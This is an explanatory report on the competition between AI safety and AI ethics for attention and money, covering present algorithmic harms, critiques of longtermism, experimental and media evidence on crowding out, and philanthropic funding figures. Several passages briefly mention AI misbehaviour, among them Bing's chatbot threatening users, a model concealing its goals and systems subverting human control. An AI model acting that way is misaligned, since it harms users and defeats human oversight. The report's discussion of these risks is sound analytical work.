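Other funders, including the ordinary sources of academic money, also influence research. A computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that he avoided AI safety because he would lose his funding and could no longer support his students. Companies may have more influence than any philanthropist because their laboratories dominate leading conferences and control the resources needed to build large models, according to the AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*.

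Donors help decide, though not alone, which risks get experts, and they influence what sort of work those experts do. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* finds donors' grants unusually focused on technical problems rather than social ones. Metcalf thinks most work on AI is already practical and useful but lacks the "money and attention and coherence" of the other side.

### Harms that are certain, and the people they fall on

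AI has already hurt people, so the case for funding work on present harms doesn't depend on a forecast. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, describe how the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused families of fraud based on AI risk profiles. Its demands for repayment pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty. In another case, a health system's software used past spending on patients to estimate how much care they needed. Because less had been spent on Black patients, the software underestimated their needs. Both writers signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, so some people in AI safety also recognize these harms.

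Loi and colleagues think longtermists make uncertain risks look as solid as certain ones. Expert surveys about superintelligence collect opinions rather than observed frequencies. Longtermists multiply an estimate of, say, 1% from such a survey by an almost unlimited number of future lives, and the product exceeds any harm to people now. The result looks precise but depends almost entirely on two numbers that nobody has measured.

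This is a strong objection to using such a calculation to determine a budget, but a much weaker reason to spend nothing. A government that ignores a danger because it has no statistics is also guessing, since it acts as if the probability were close to zero. The objection also doesn't apply to the version of the argument that counts only people alive today.

Loi and colleagues also object that the calculation leaves out long causal chains. In one such chain, human rights violations weaken democracies, which then fail to cooperate and so cannot deal with an existential threat. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, but acknowledge that it would take empirical research to establish how much analysts undervalue such chains. If they are right, some work on present harms belongs in the budget for preventing catastrophe.

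They also argue from rights. On many moral views, nobody may violate a person's basic rights to produce a larger benefit elsewhere, so it is a mistake to add up such violations and weigh them against extinction. This rules out a tax authority ruining innocent families because its software saves money. It gives donors less guidance, because someone who funds safety research instead of a legal charity has violated nobody's rights. A rule against violating rights also doesn't determine how much to spend on preventing violations by others. The argument is therefore stronger when addressed to governments, which have a duty to protect their citizens, than to philanthropists.

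Jecker and colleagues question who makes these choices. They cite a 2022 description of the typical effective altruist as a white, university-educated man in his twenties living in North America or Europe, and doubt that such a group can represent all humanity. William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, acknowledges that longtermism endorses moving resources from present concerns, such as global poverty, to preventing existential risk. He compares longtermists to abolitionists and feminists, whom later generations thank. Jecker and colleagues answer that those campaigners fought injustices of their own time, and that never coming to exist wrongs no one. Their second point does not apply to people already alive, because an AI that killed them would wrong them.

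*Whose Safety?* is more radical. Silva and her co-author, Serena Oduro, start from the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he were humanity itself. They apply this to AI safety, arguing that whoever defines it decides whose well-being stands for everyone's, and so whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose as mere "bias". In their view, racism against Black people has been catastrophic for centuries, and safety researchers overlook it because of whom it harms.

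Their best evidence comes from the safety policies of AI companies. Most of these policies require a company to act when a model comes close to dangerous abilities in weapons or cyberattacks, or could escape human control. Few require action when a model disadvantages Black people in housing or employment. The two exceptions are Nvidia's policy, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. Silva also cites studies in which filters for toxic language worked badly for speakers of African American English. The filters were safety measures, but the researchers presented the harm as a matter of ethics. In her sample of conference abstracts, no safety paper named Black communities, although under her definitions most work on bias counted as ethics from the start.

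Severity is a simpler explanation for at least part of this. Extinction would kill everyone, including every Black person, so a researcher can rank it first without valuing anyone's life less. Silva quotes Hinton's ranking of the two dangers but leaves out his statement that people should confront bias urgently. But severity cannot explain everything, because a cyberattack serious enough to trigger a company's policy may fall far short of extinction, and discrimination against millions could do comparable damage. Silva's theory does not refute the case for preventing extinction, but it is much more persuasive as a criticism of companies that prepare for some large harms and have no plan for others.

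### Talk of extinction and company conduct

Loi and colleagues argue that extinction is a convenient danger for a company to discuss, because its profits are safe if AI stays under control and nobody will be left to care about them if it doesn't. They say the company can also point to its safety research as proof of responsibility and avoid answering for harm it has already done.

But prevention can cost a company money long before anyone knows the outcome, as the proposed six-month halt in training would have. The argument holds only where a company can talk about extinction and still decide for itself how to respond.

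A cruder version of the charge is that the companies invented the danger to advertise their products. Brauner and Chan, who helped write the 2023 statement and collect its signatures, answer that more than 100 professors of AI signed it and that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry. Academics may still depend on industry grants, so their signatures do not prove independence, but they do make it very hard to call the statement a company ploy.

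Many technology executives have also played the danger down. Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos called the idea overhyped in 2018. In 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. That year Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips AI developers need, compared the technology to a microwave oven. He would have had as much reason as anyone to spread fear of extinction if it were good for sales. Sam Altman of OpenAI also played the danger down more as his company grew. In 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but by November 2023 he said he did not think everyone would go extinct.

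These replies refute the claim that the whole industry promotes fear for profit. The TESCREAL thesis also counts against it, because Torres thinks the founders of the leading laboratories believed in superintelligence before there was much money in it. But none of this refutes the narrower charge that a few laboratories may sincerely fear extinction and still benefit when politicians discuss future machines instead of current products.

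Companies that say they fear their tools could end humanity can choose not to release them, and Buolamwini suggests judging their sincerity by that choice. An executive might answer that a less careful rival would release something similar anyway. Lawmakers have good reason to be wary of that answer, since it would excuse almost any release, but a company's hypocrisy would not make the danger smaller.

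## The view that the two do not compete, and the evidence on crowding out

Some people in AI safety and AI ethics reject the premise, common to the cases for both fields, that the two compete for the same resources. They say that the same failings by companies and governments cause both kinds of harm, and that the same lobbyists oppose rules against either. They also expect people who start to worry about one danger of AI to worry more about the others.

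Whether they are right is partly a factual question. Crowding out means that one cause loses money or attention because another gains it, and a falling share does not prove it. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 articles on the dangers of AI in one year, 10 of them about extinction and the rest about present harms. The next year it prints 300, 60 of them about extinction. The share on present harms falls from 90% to 80%, but the number of articles rises from 90 to 240. Extinction has crowded out present harms only if the newspaper would otherwise have printed more than 240 articles about them. Nobody can observe what it would have printed, so all the evidence on crowding out is indirect.

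### Shared causes

In their Time essay defending the 2023 statement on extinction, Brauner and Chan trace both kinds of harm to the same causes, one of which is that developers do not know how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended. Their example is the hospital software that underestimated Black patients' needs. A safety researcher would call its use of past spending to measure need a badly specified objective, and the same fault in a far more capable system could make it pursue goals that nobody wanted.

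The other root cause Brauner and Chan identify is competition combined with weak accountability, which rewards organisations for deploying systems before anyone has checked them properly. For example, Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users, and the Dutch tax authority replaced human judgement with software for efficiency. Brauner and Chan expect the same pressure to push organisations to replace expensive workers with AI, test less and give systems more autonomy, until AI runs much of the economy and the armed forces.

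They propose four remedies that would help with both kinds of harm:

- The public should have more control over computing power and data. Governments could, for instance, monitor who uses large amounts of computing power and for what purpose.
- Independent auditors should examine AI laboratories. Auditors have already exposed bias in face recognition, and they might one day catch a system subverting human control.
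- People should oversee critical decisions, and nobody should use AI for very dangerous purposes such as lethal autonomous weapons.
- Companies should spend less on making AI smarter and more on making it safe and transparent and on studying its social effects. Groups outside the industry should get much more public funding.

The last proposal matters most for the dispute over money because it would take resources from AI development, so both fields could grow without taking from each other.

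Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found, in 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, that researchers in both fields also worry about opacity and doubt that standard tests are reliable. Ethics researchers want tests that measure fairness properly, while safety researchers want tests that catch poor performance and dangerous abilities. A statistical comparison of titles and abstracts suggests that safety papers have become more similar to ethics papers over the years. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that some of the recent similarity may come from AI writing tools, which make all scientific prose more alike.

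Harms with a common cause can still need different remedies. Choosing a better measure of medical need would repair the hospital software but do nothing about a model that conceals its goals. An auditor with ten days to examine a system has to divide them between testing for discrimination and testing for dangerous abilities. Swoboda and colleagues, who mostly reject the idea that the fields compete, note that someone worried about present harms may want developers to remove biased and toxic material from training data, which some accounts of existential risk imply would be ineffective. Shared causes are a good reason to fund some work jointly, but they don't determine how to divide the money for everything else.

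### A shared opponent

The political version of the argument is that both fields should be fighting the technology industry. *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, a 2024 article in Transformer, responds to critics who accuse the safety community of pushing speculative risks in Washington. The author, who counts himself part of that community, agrees that safety groups were spending more on policy advocacy than before. But he says they were spending little compared with the technology companies, which according to Politico were spending tens of millions of dollars to block strict rules on advanced AI.

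One author points out that safety and ethics advocates both supported the European Union's AI Act and the 2023 US executive order on AI. He also counted thirty Meta lobbyists working on AI. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that two-thirds of the meetings members of the European Parliament held about AI in 2023 were with companies and trade associations.

He also quotes Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, who wanted people to pay less attention to "speculative future risks" and more to current problems, such as detecting AI-generated content. The author doubts that Meta cares much about present harms and suspects that it benefits from keeping its critics divided, though he has no direct evidence of that motive. The example complicates the charge that companies talk about extinction to avoid scrutiny, because a company that opposes rules for advanced AI can talk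 about present harms for the same reason.

A common opponent gives the two fields a reason to support the same bills, but they can still apply to the same foundation for money. The essay is about lobbying, so it has little evidence on whether the money behind safety advocacy would otherwise have gone to work on present harms.

### How the two fields deal with each other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways in which people respond to the tension between the fields.

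*Radical confrontation* tries to discredit the other side, for example by claiming that the founders of AI safety had bad intentions or by dismissing AI ethics as irrelevant to humanity's future. Careful criticism can reveal hidden assumptions, but the authors think hasty blog posts and social media quarrels mostly harden the division. Newcomers who expected an intellectual disagreement find hostility, and people with mixed or uncertain views have little room in the debate.

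*Disengagement* means refusing to discuss the tension. Researchers may say they prefer to get on with the technical work, or they may treat the dispute as a clash of personalities. This avoids conflict but leaves caricatures uncorrected, such as the idea that every safety researcher is a committed longtermist or that AI ethics is only about fair algorithms.

*Compartmentalised coexistence* means that both sides attend the same conferences and sit on the same committees but pursue separate agendas, one on fairness and the other on alignment, the task of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Problems that involve both can then go unstudied, and each field may rediscover ideas the other already has.

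In *critical bridging*, people state their disagreements openly and look for work they can do together, such as testing a system jointly or writing a common standard for evaluating it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour this approach, but only for research problems. They do not try to reconcile the two communities or their moral philosophies.

People who say that society can worry about two things at once are usually defending coexistence, in which each field keeps its own budget. Bridging the fields would require more from funders, who would have to pay for work that neither field would do alone, such as an audit that checks for both discrimination and dangerous abilities. The two fields could still compete for money even if they got along well, because better relations would not increase the funding available.

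### The finite-attention argument

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema in July 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say that society cannot make everything a priority. Three of the four are academics in Montreal, and Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google.

The argument that AI safety and AI ethics compete is that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics cannot study every risk, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public debate tends to focus on a few subjects. Richards and colleagues say that making extinction from AI a global priority "necessarily implies" taking attention and resources from AI's effects on workers, privacy, biased decisions and its use by authoritarian governments. They compare extinction from AI with an asteroid strike, on which society spends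 relatively little because more likely problems need the money.

They do not want research on existential risk to stop, and they accept that some of it would bring immediate benefits. They also concede that talk of a rogue superintelligence may draw policymakers' attention to AI safety in general, but they worry that such an emotive subject could backfire.

Their essay describes another kind of conflict, over what the rules should say. Limiting the open release of AI models could help prevent an uncontrollable system from emerging, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. Extra money or parliamentary time would not remove this conflict, because a law cannot both restrict open release and leave it unrestricted.

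But "necessarily" is too strong. A new priority has to take time or money from something, but that need not be the most similar cause. A legislature that spends a day on extinction from AI might otherwise have spent it on farm subsidies. Its members might also come to take AI seriously that day and schedule another on discrimination.

The blogger Scott Alexander asked when worrying about one thing really reduces worry about another. He was responding to the economist Daron Acemoglu, who had argued in the Washington Post that people should worry about the AI already in use instead of superintelligence. Alexander thought nobody would use the same reasoning to say that we should worry about smaller conflicts, such as the civil war in Ethiopia, instead of nuclear war, or that we should forget pandemic preparedness because people are dying of pneumonia now. If he was right, critics were demanding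 a choice about AI that they would not demand elsewhere.

Many commenters on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, disagreed. Some had heard such arguments, including articles from early 2020 that told people to worry about flu instead of the new coronavirus. One suggested that whether concerns compete depends on the resource. Time spent debating one bill on the Senate floor is lost to every other bill, but students talking through the night can worry about as many things as they like. Another thought a subject crowds out others only when it already takes up a large share of attention. In this commenter's view, controversial police shootings might take up that much, but long-term AI risk did not.

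Those two suggestions imply that crowding out is most likely where the supply of money or attention is fixed and one cause already takes much of it. Public concern, press coverage, lawmakers' time and grants therefore each need a separate test.

### Public concern

In the largest test of public opinion, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines about existential risks, each with a short introduction. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ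 in subject but not in style.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits on up to three measures. "Capability" was how likely they thought AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. "Likelihood" was how likely the problem was to happen within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it did. Hoes and Gilardi added the last two measures after the first experiment, when they realised that the capability question might be combining likelihood and impact.

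The existential headlines made people take catastrophe more seriously, raising the capability rating for existential risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows the headlines' effect on those ratings.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
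|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, a few would fall below 0.05 by chance, so they adjusted the p-values.

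Only the first result in the table passes the threshold, and it shows an increase in concern about immediate harms. The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which only just misses the threshold and amounts to about a twentieth of the scale. The third experiment was larger and did not find a similar fall. However, it differed from the second in that all its participants were American and each rated every statement instead of one per category.

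The paper's title is therefore more definite than its results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi say only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes was also careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* overstates the results in the other direction by treating them as clear evidence that existential warnings increase concern about present harms. The increase was clear in one experiment but not in the next.

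In the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is strange if they were picturing the end of humanity. Perhaps they gave high ratings to anything that sounded serious.

Participants could also rate both dangers highly, without the trade-off a foundation faces when it divides its money between applicants. In the earlier experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank outcomes and to sign a petition for responsible AI development, which would come closer to a real choice, but their article reports results only for the ratings. Reading five headlines in one sitting may not have the same effect as years of news coverage. A commenter under the blog post also pointed out that the finding runs in only one direction, so it does not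 establish that talk of present harms leaves concern about extinction intact.

In a much smaller survey of 82 people, written up as a course project on AI safety, respondents who were asked about AI safety first were no less concerned about AI bias and were more supportive of policies against it. The sample is too small to be strong evidence, and supporting research funding in a questionnaire is different from paying for it.

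Campaigners have some reason to doubt that extinction can monopolise public concern. CFG's *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper on how to mobilise the public, argues that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public engagement, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about nearby harms such as lost jobs. Its authors want to persuade people, so they are not neutral, but their advice would make little sense if extinction were already crowding out all other concerns.

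For public concern, then, the evidence is against crowding out, at least over the short time that an experiment can measure.

### Press coverage and online interest

News coverage could still focus on extinction even if readers keep their other worries. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published by outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to list every negative effect the articles mentioned, 47,731 in total, and sorted them into six categories. Societal risks were the most common, followed by risks to legal and other rights, unsafe content and cognitive risks. Existential risks were fifth, ahead of only environmental ones.

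*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), also by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, covers six countries over the same period and ranks socioeconomic and environmental risks first. The environment comes last in the other ranking and first in this one because this one combines it with social and economic harms, so such rankings depend heavily on how researchers draw the categories. In the United States, left-leaning outlets wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental risks, and right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use of AI.

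Both samples include only articles that the researchers could collect freely, so they leave out much of what newspapers publish behind paywalls. They also add up coverage over almost three years. Extinction did not dominate the press over the whole period, but the totals don't show whether coverage of present harms fell in the weeks after the open letter or the extinction statement.

An analysis posted on an online forum in late 2023 does look at change over time, and Swoboda and colleagues rely on it in rejecting the distraction argument. Its author works in AI governance and says he is closer to the safety side. He considers five kinds of evidence: new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of people in AI ethics, grants to organisations that work on present harms, and the history of environmentalism. He calls each weak on its own but thinks that together they give some reason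 to doubt crowding out.

ChatGPT made people more interested in everything to do with AI, so a simple before-and-after comparison of Google searches would mislead. The author therefore used a causal model in which general interest in AI raises searches for both existential risk and topics such as algorithmic bias. After adjusting for general interest, the author treated any remaining link between the two kinds of search as the effect of interest in existential risk. That is valid only if no other hidden factor drives both. A public debate between the two camps would break this assumption, because it could lead people to look up both sides at once.

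The author tested 14 topics, people and organisations, and measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much a topic's search interest normally varies. For ten of the 14, the range of plausible effects included zero. Among the other four, when interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 and searches for Emily Bender also rose. Even the 0.3 effects are fairly small.

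The search results are mixed. The author says the copyright result is weak evidence, since most searches for the term may have nothing to do with AI. But the small loss for "AI ethics" is harder to dismiss, and the gain for Bender may reflect curiosity about a well-known critic of extinction warnings more than concern about the harms she studies. Similar curiosity may explain why Bender, Meredith Whittaker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suddenly gained Twitter followers around the time existential risk was in the news.

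His comparison with environmentalism is also inconclusive. He doubts some people's claim that campaigners against local pollution never complain about climate change taking all the attention. He thinks the complaint is rare mainly because few environmentalists care about local problems but not climate change. Exposure to outdoor air pollution has fallen in richer countries despite decades of concern about the climate, but it might have fallen faster without that concern.

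The press and search evidence makes a large, general loss of attention unlikely, but it is too coarse to rule out smaller losses for particular topics.

### Lawmakers' time

Lawmakers' time is the scarcest of these resources. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. In total, the hearings had 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. With so little time, who gets invited and what they talk about could matter a great deal.

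Public opinion is a poor guide to how institutions divide money and attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple theory of distraction in individuals, but says the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The paper also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

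Narayanan, who co-writes *AI Snake Oil*, admits in remarks reproduced in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* that he was wrong about the distraction argument. He thinks distraction has not happened in either the opinions of individuals or the work of advocacy coalitions that influence policy. Since President Biden's executive order in October 2023, he has seen the safety and ethics coalitions benefit from each other even though they are generally unwilling to work together. His testimony carries some weight because he changed his mind, but it is still one observer's judgement.

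The executive order supports his view. The administration issued it within months of the extinction statement, and it covered bias, fraud, deception, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who argued that ranking extinction first diverts resources and lawmakers' attention, called the order "quite comprehensive". In the second half of 2023, members of Congress also introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes, election interference and other present concerns. These bills are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because Congress is short of time for debate and votes, and introducing a bill uses little of it.

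The forum analysis, despite its overall conclusion, counts the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held in November 2023, as some evidence of crowding out. Three of the summit's four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. Leaving those harms to others meant less time for them at the summit, though it may be a sensible division of labour.

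American states have paid more attention to present harms. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares the reports of state committees on AI with research on human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Discrimination and toxic content appear in 61% of the committee reports, misinformation in 44% and overreliance on AI in 27%. None of the reports addressed the risk of AI pursuing its own goals or conflicting with human ones, although 48% of the research papers did. The comparison is a rough measure, since a report may mention a subject only briefly and may not lead to a law. But if concern about extinction had taken over these committees' agendas, their reports should show some sign of it.

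California passed laws on deepfakes, but its governor vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks. This fits the same pattern, and Swoboda and colleagues use it as evidence against the claim that talk of extinction steers politicians toward future dangers. A supporter of AI safety could also conclude that state politicians are neglecting catastrophic risks.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* claims that crowding out runs in the opposite direction, with AI ethics hurting AI safety. It says that some American politicians came to dislike the word "safety" because they associated it with AI ethics, and then would not listen to warnings about existential risk. It gives no data. If this is right, one field can damage the other's reputation without taking any of its time.

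In the United States, attention to existential risk does not seem to have pushed present harms off the agenda in 2023 and 2024, while at the British summit it probably took time from them. Neither finding shows what lawmakers would have done without warnings about extinction, because the evidence would not reveal, for example, a discrimination bill that a committee never got round to.

### Grants

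There is even less evidence on money. The forum analysis lists grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two large funders of AI ethics, to three organisations between 2019 and 2023. If extinction warnings had quickly drawn money away from AI ethics, these organisations should have had trouble renewing their grants after the spring of 2023.

Ford and MacArthur increased their grants to three AI ethics groups. In August 2023, Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, after a 2021 grant of $0.57 million over five, an increase from about $0.11 million to $0.44 million a year. Ford's support for DAIR rose from about $0.33 million to $0.55 million a year with a new two-year grant of $1.10 million. MacArthur's two-year grants to AI for the People, a smaller group, rose from $0.20 million in 2021 to $0.35 million in 2023. MacArthur also gave the Algorithmic Justice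 League $0.50 million over two years in 2023.

On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced that they intended to give more than $200 million for work on the present harms of AI. They set no timetable, and the pledge cannot count as money received.

The author admits that foundations can take months to approve a grant, and that changes in opinion may take longer to reach them. Ford may have started working on its August decisions before the extinction statement. He does not know when in 2023 MacArthur made its grants, so they may even predate the March open letter. He thinks the figures make only the worst and most immediate forms of crowding out implausible.

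The choice of foundations also limits the test. Ford and MacArthur were already committed to AI ethics, so they were unlikely to be the first to leave. A better test would track whether donors who might fund either field cut funding for one when they increased it for the other. It would also include new organisations, which may never get a first grant and so would not appear in a list of renewals.

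Grants could also differ from lawmakers' time because donors can increase the total. If someone who cares only about human extinction makes a fortune and gives it to AI safety, AI ethics loses nothing it would otherwise have received. But if a foundation with a fixed budget for AI moves $10 million from one field to the other, the first field loses that amount. Both could happen in the same year, and the totals for the two fields would not show how much of the change came from each.

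The 2023 renewals are therefore evidence against a sudden collapse in funding for AI ethics, but not against slower crowding out. They are also too few to describe philanthropic funding in 2026, which has changed greatly since they were made.

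## How philanthropic money is divided

Philanthropic giving to AI safety has risen within a decade from a few million dollars a year to hundreds of millions. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put the field's total spending at $6.56 million for 2016. According to the figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), thirteen funders gave about $566 million in 2025, and Manifund's estimates for the same funders in 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion. Manifund, a platform where donors fund AI safety projects, is one of the thirteen.

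The largest pledge to AI ethics comes from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that announced a $500 million, five-year programme in October 2025. The European AI & Society Fund, which is much smaller, pools money from foundations and distributes it to civil society groups in Europe. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to fund AI safety and also gives to community groups whose work fits neither field well.

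Funding announcements mix grants, plans and pledges. A grant is money awarded to a named recipient, who may get it in instalments over several years. A plan is a forecast of what a funder will give, and may be somebody else's guess. A pledge is a donor's promise to give money before choosing any recipients, and it can go unfulfilled without public notice. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. According to Manifund, the foundation seems never to have given the money, and the announcement is no longer on the foundation's website.

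The table lists the three kinds of figure separately, as of 1 November 2026. An empty cell means the funder announced no figure of that kind, or its figure is already in another column. The AI safety figures come from Manifund.

| Field | Funder | Grants awarded or paid | Plans | Pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Coefficient Giving | $409m (2025) | $1bn for all catastrophic risks (2026) | |
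| AI safety | OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience programme | No list of grants yet | $250m (2026) | |
| AI safety | Longview Philanthropy | $60m (2025) | $200m (2026) | |
| AI safety | Macroscopic | $30m (2025) | Up to $100m for all its causes (2026) | |
| AI safety | Astralis Foundation | Over $30m (first 18 months) | $100m (2026) | |
| AI safety | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m (2025) | $64m (2026) | |
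| AI safety | Seven smaller funders | $32m (2025) | $138m (2026) | €50m over three to seven years, from one of the seven (September 2026) |
| Ethics and harms work | Humanity AI | $8m (May 2026) | $10m open call (September 2026) | $500m over five years (October 2025) |
| Ethics and harms work | MacArthur Foundation, grants alongside Humanity AI | $10m (after October 2025) | | |
| Ethics and harms work | European AI & Society Fund | €13.6m (since 2020) | | €10m from 18 partners (over 18 months) |
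| Ethics and harms work | Ford and MacArthur, grants to three groups | $3.3m (2023) | | |
| Ethics and harms work | Ten American philanthropies | | | Over $200m, no timetable (November 2023) |
| Neither, or unclear | OpenAI Foundation, People-First AI Fund | $50m (from December 2025) | | $50m (2026) |

### How giving to AI safety grew

In 2014 almost all work on AI safety took place at two institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and MIRI, which together spent $1.75 million. Spending roughly doubled to $3.28 million in 2015 and doubled again in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme. The Centre for Effective Altruism forecast $10.5 million for 2017, which it called a very loose guess.

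Manifund's total for 2025 is more than fifty times that forecast, although the two figures measure different things. Manifund counts what donors gave, whereas the Centre counted what organisations spent, including what Google DeepMind and other companies spent on safety researchers, at roughly $300,000 per person. Removing the companies from the Centre's figure would make the rise larger, so the mismatch is no reason to doubt that the money grew enormously.

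Most of the growth came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which accounts for 72% of the 2025 total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has financed since 2019, gave $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, gave $5–6 million a year up to 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026.

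Small applicants may therefore have benefited less from the boom than the totals suggest. In a $1 million round of small grants in 2026, reviewers endorsed 91 of the 581 applications, but the money covered only 33 projects. Other funders have since started supporting small applicants. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had given $9.15 million through 1,276 grants by 1 November 2026, nearly all of it that year.

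Even the figure for 2025 depends on what counts as AI safety. Manifund reached $409 million for Coefficient Giving by adding two of its public grant lists, $324.3 million from a fund for AI and $85.0 million from a fund for opportunities across global catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving said in September 2026 that it had committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. Using that figure instead lowers the total for all thirteen from $566 million to $508 million, so no one can safely be more precise about 2025 than "about half a billion dollars."

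### The $1.85 billion expected for 2026

The total for 2026 is much less solid. Five funders supply $1.65 billion of it, and for none of the five is the figure a record of grants to AI safety:

- Coefficient Giving is allocating $1 billion to all catastrophic risks, of which AI is one.
- The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's own estimate. The foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. By 1 November it had still not published a list of recipients.
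- Longview Philanthropy mostly advises rich donors. Its $200 million was a target in recruitment material that it has since taken down, and it now says only that 2026 will be "substantially bigger" than 2025.
- Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, plans to give up to $100 million to all its causes together, which include animal welfare.
- The Astralis Foundation's $100 million is money that it hoped to raise by the end of 2026. Its goal of making $100 million in grants is for 2027.

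Part of the apparent increase from 2025 to 2026 also comes from missing 2025 data. Manifund has no 2025 figure for Astralis or for a new German fund, so their combined $110 million for 2026 looks like new money, although Astralis had already given more than $30 million in its first 18 months.

Some dollars appear in more than one row. In 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot's own grants have a separate row. The Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million of its remaining money into Lightcone Commons, a new grant-making scheme with its own row. Manifund thinks such repeats make little difference to the total, and the ones it documents come to less than $20 million for 2026. Longview's row could contain more repeats, because Longview directs other people's money. The thirteen rows also leave out some funders, including the Future of Life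 Institute, which listed eight grants worth $7.08 million for 2025.

Recorded grants are a more reliable guide than plans. Coefficient Giving's two public lists showed 88 grants worth $287 million for 2026. Manifund knows of three grants that the lists omit: $160 million for an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. If all three belong to 2026, Coefficient Giving had awarded about $527 million, little more than half of the $1 billion.

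Adding what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round and what BlueDot and Manifund had given by November brings the total to about $606 million. That is already more than the 2025 total, with two months of the year left and several funders not yet counted. Giving almost certainly rose in 2026, but it will not be clear whether it tripled, as the plans imply, until the grants are published.

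Recommendations can also change after they are announced. The Survival and Flourishing Fund announced $64.58 million in recommendations on 30 September 2026 and had reduced the total to $63.13 million by mid-October. It publicly withdrew one recommendation in between and warns that other details may still change.

### Humanity AI's pledge and its first grants

Humanity AI's $500 million covers both grants that its ten foundations make individually, in line with the coalition's aims, and joint grants from a pooled fund. The partners include the Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Packard foundations and the Omidyar Network. Spread evenly, the pledge comes to $100 million a year, or $10 million a year from each foundation.

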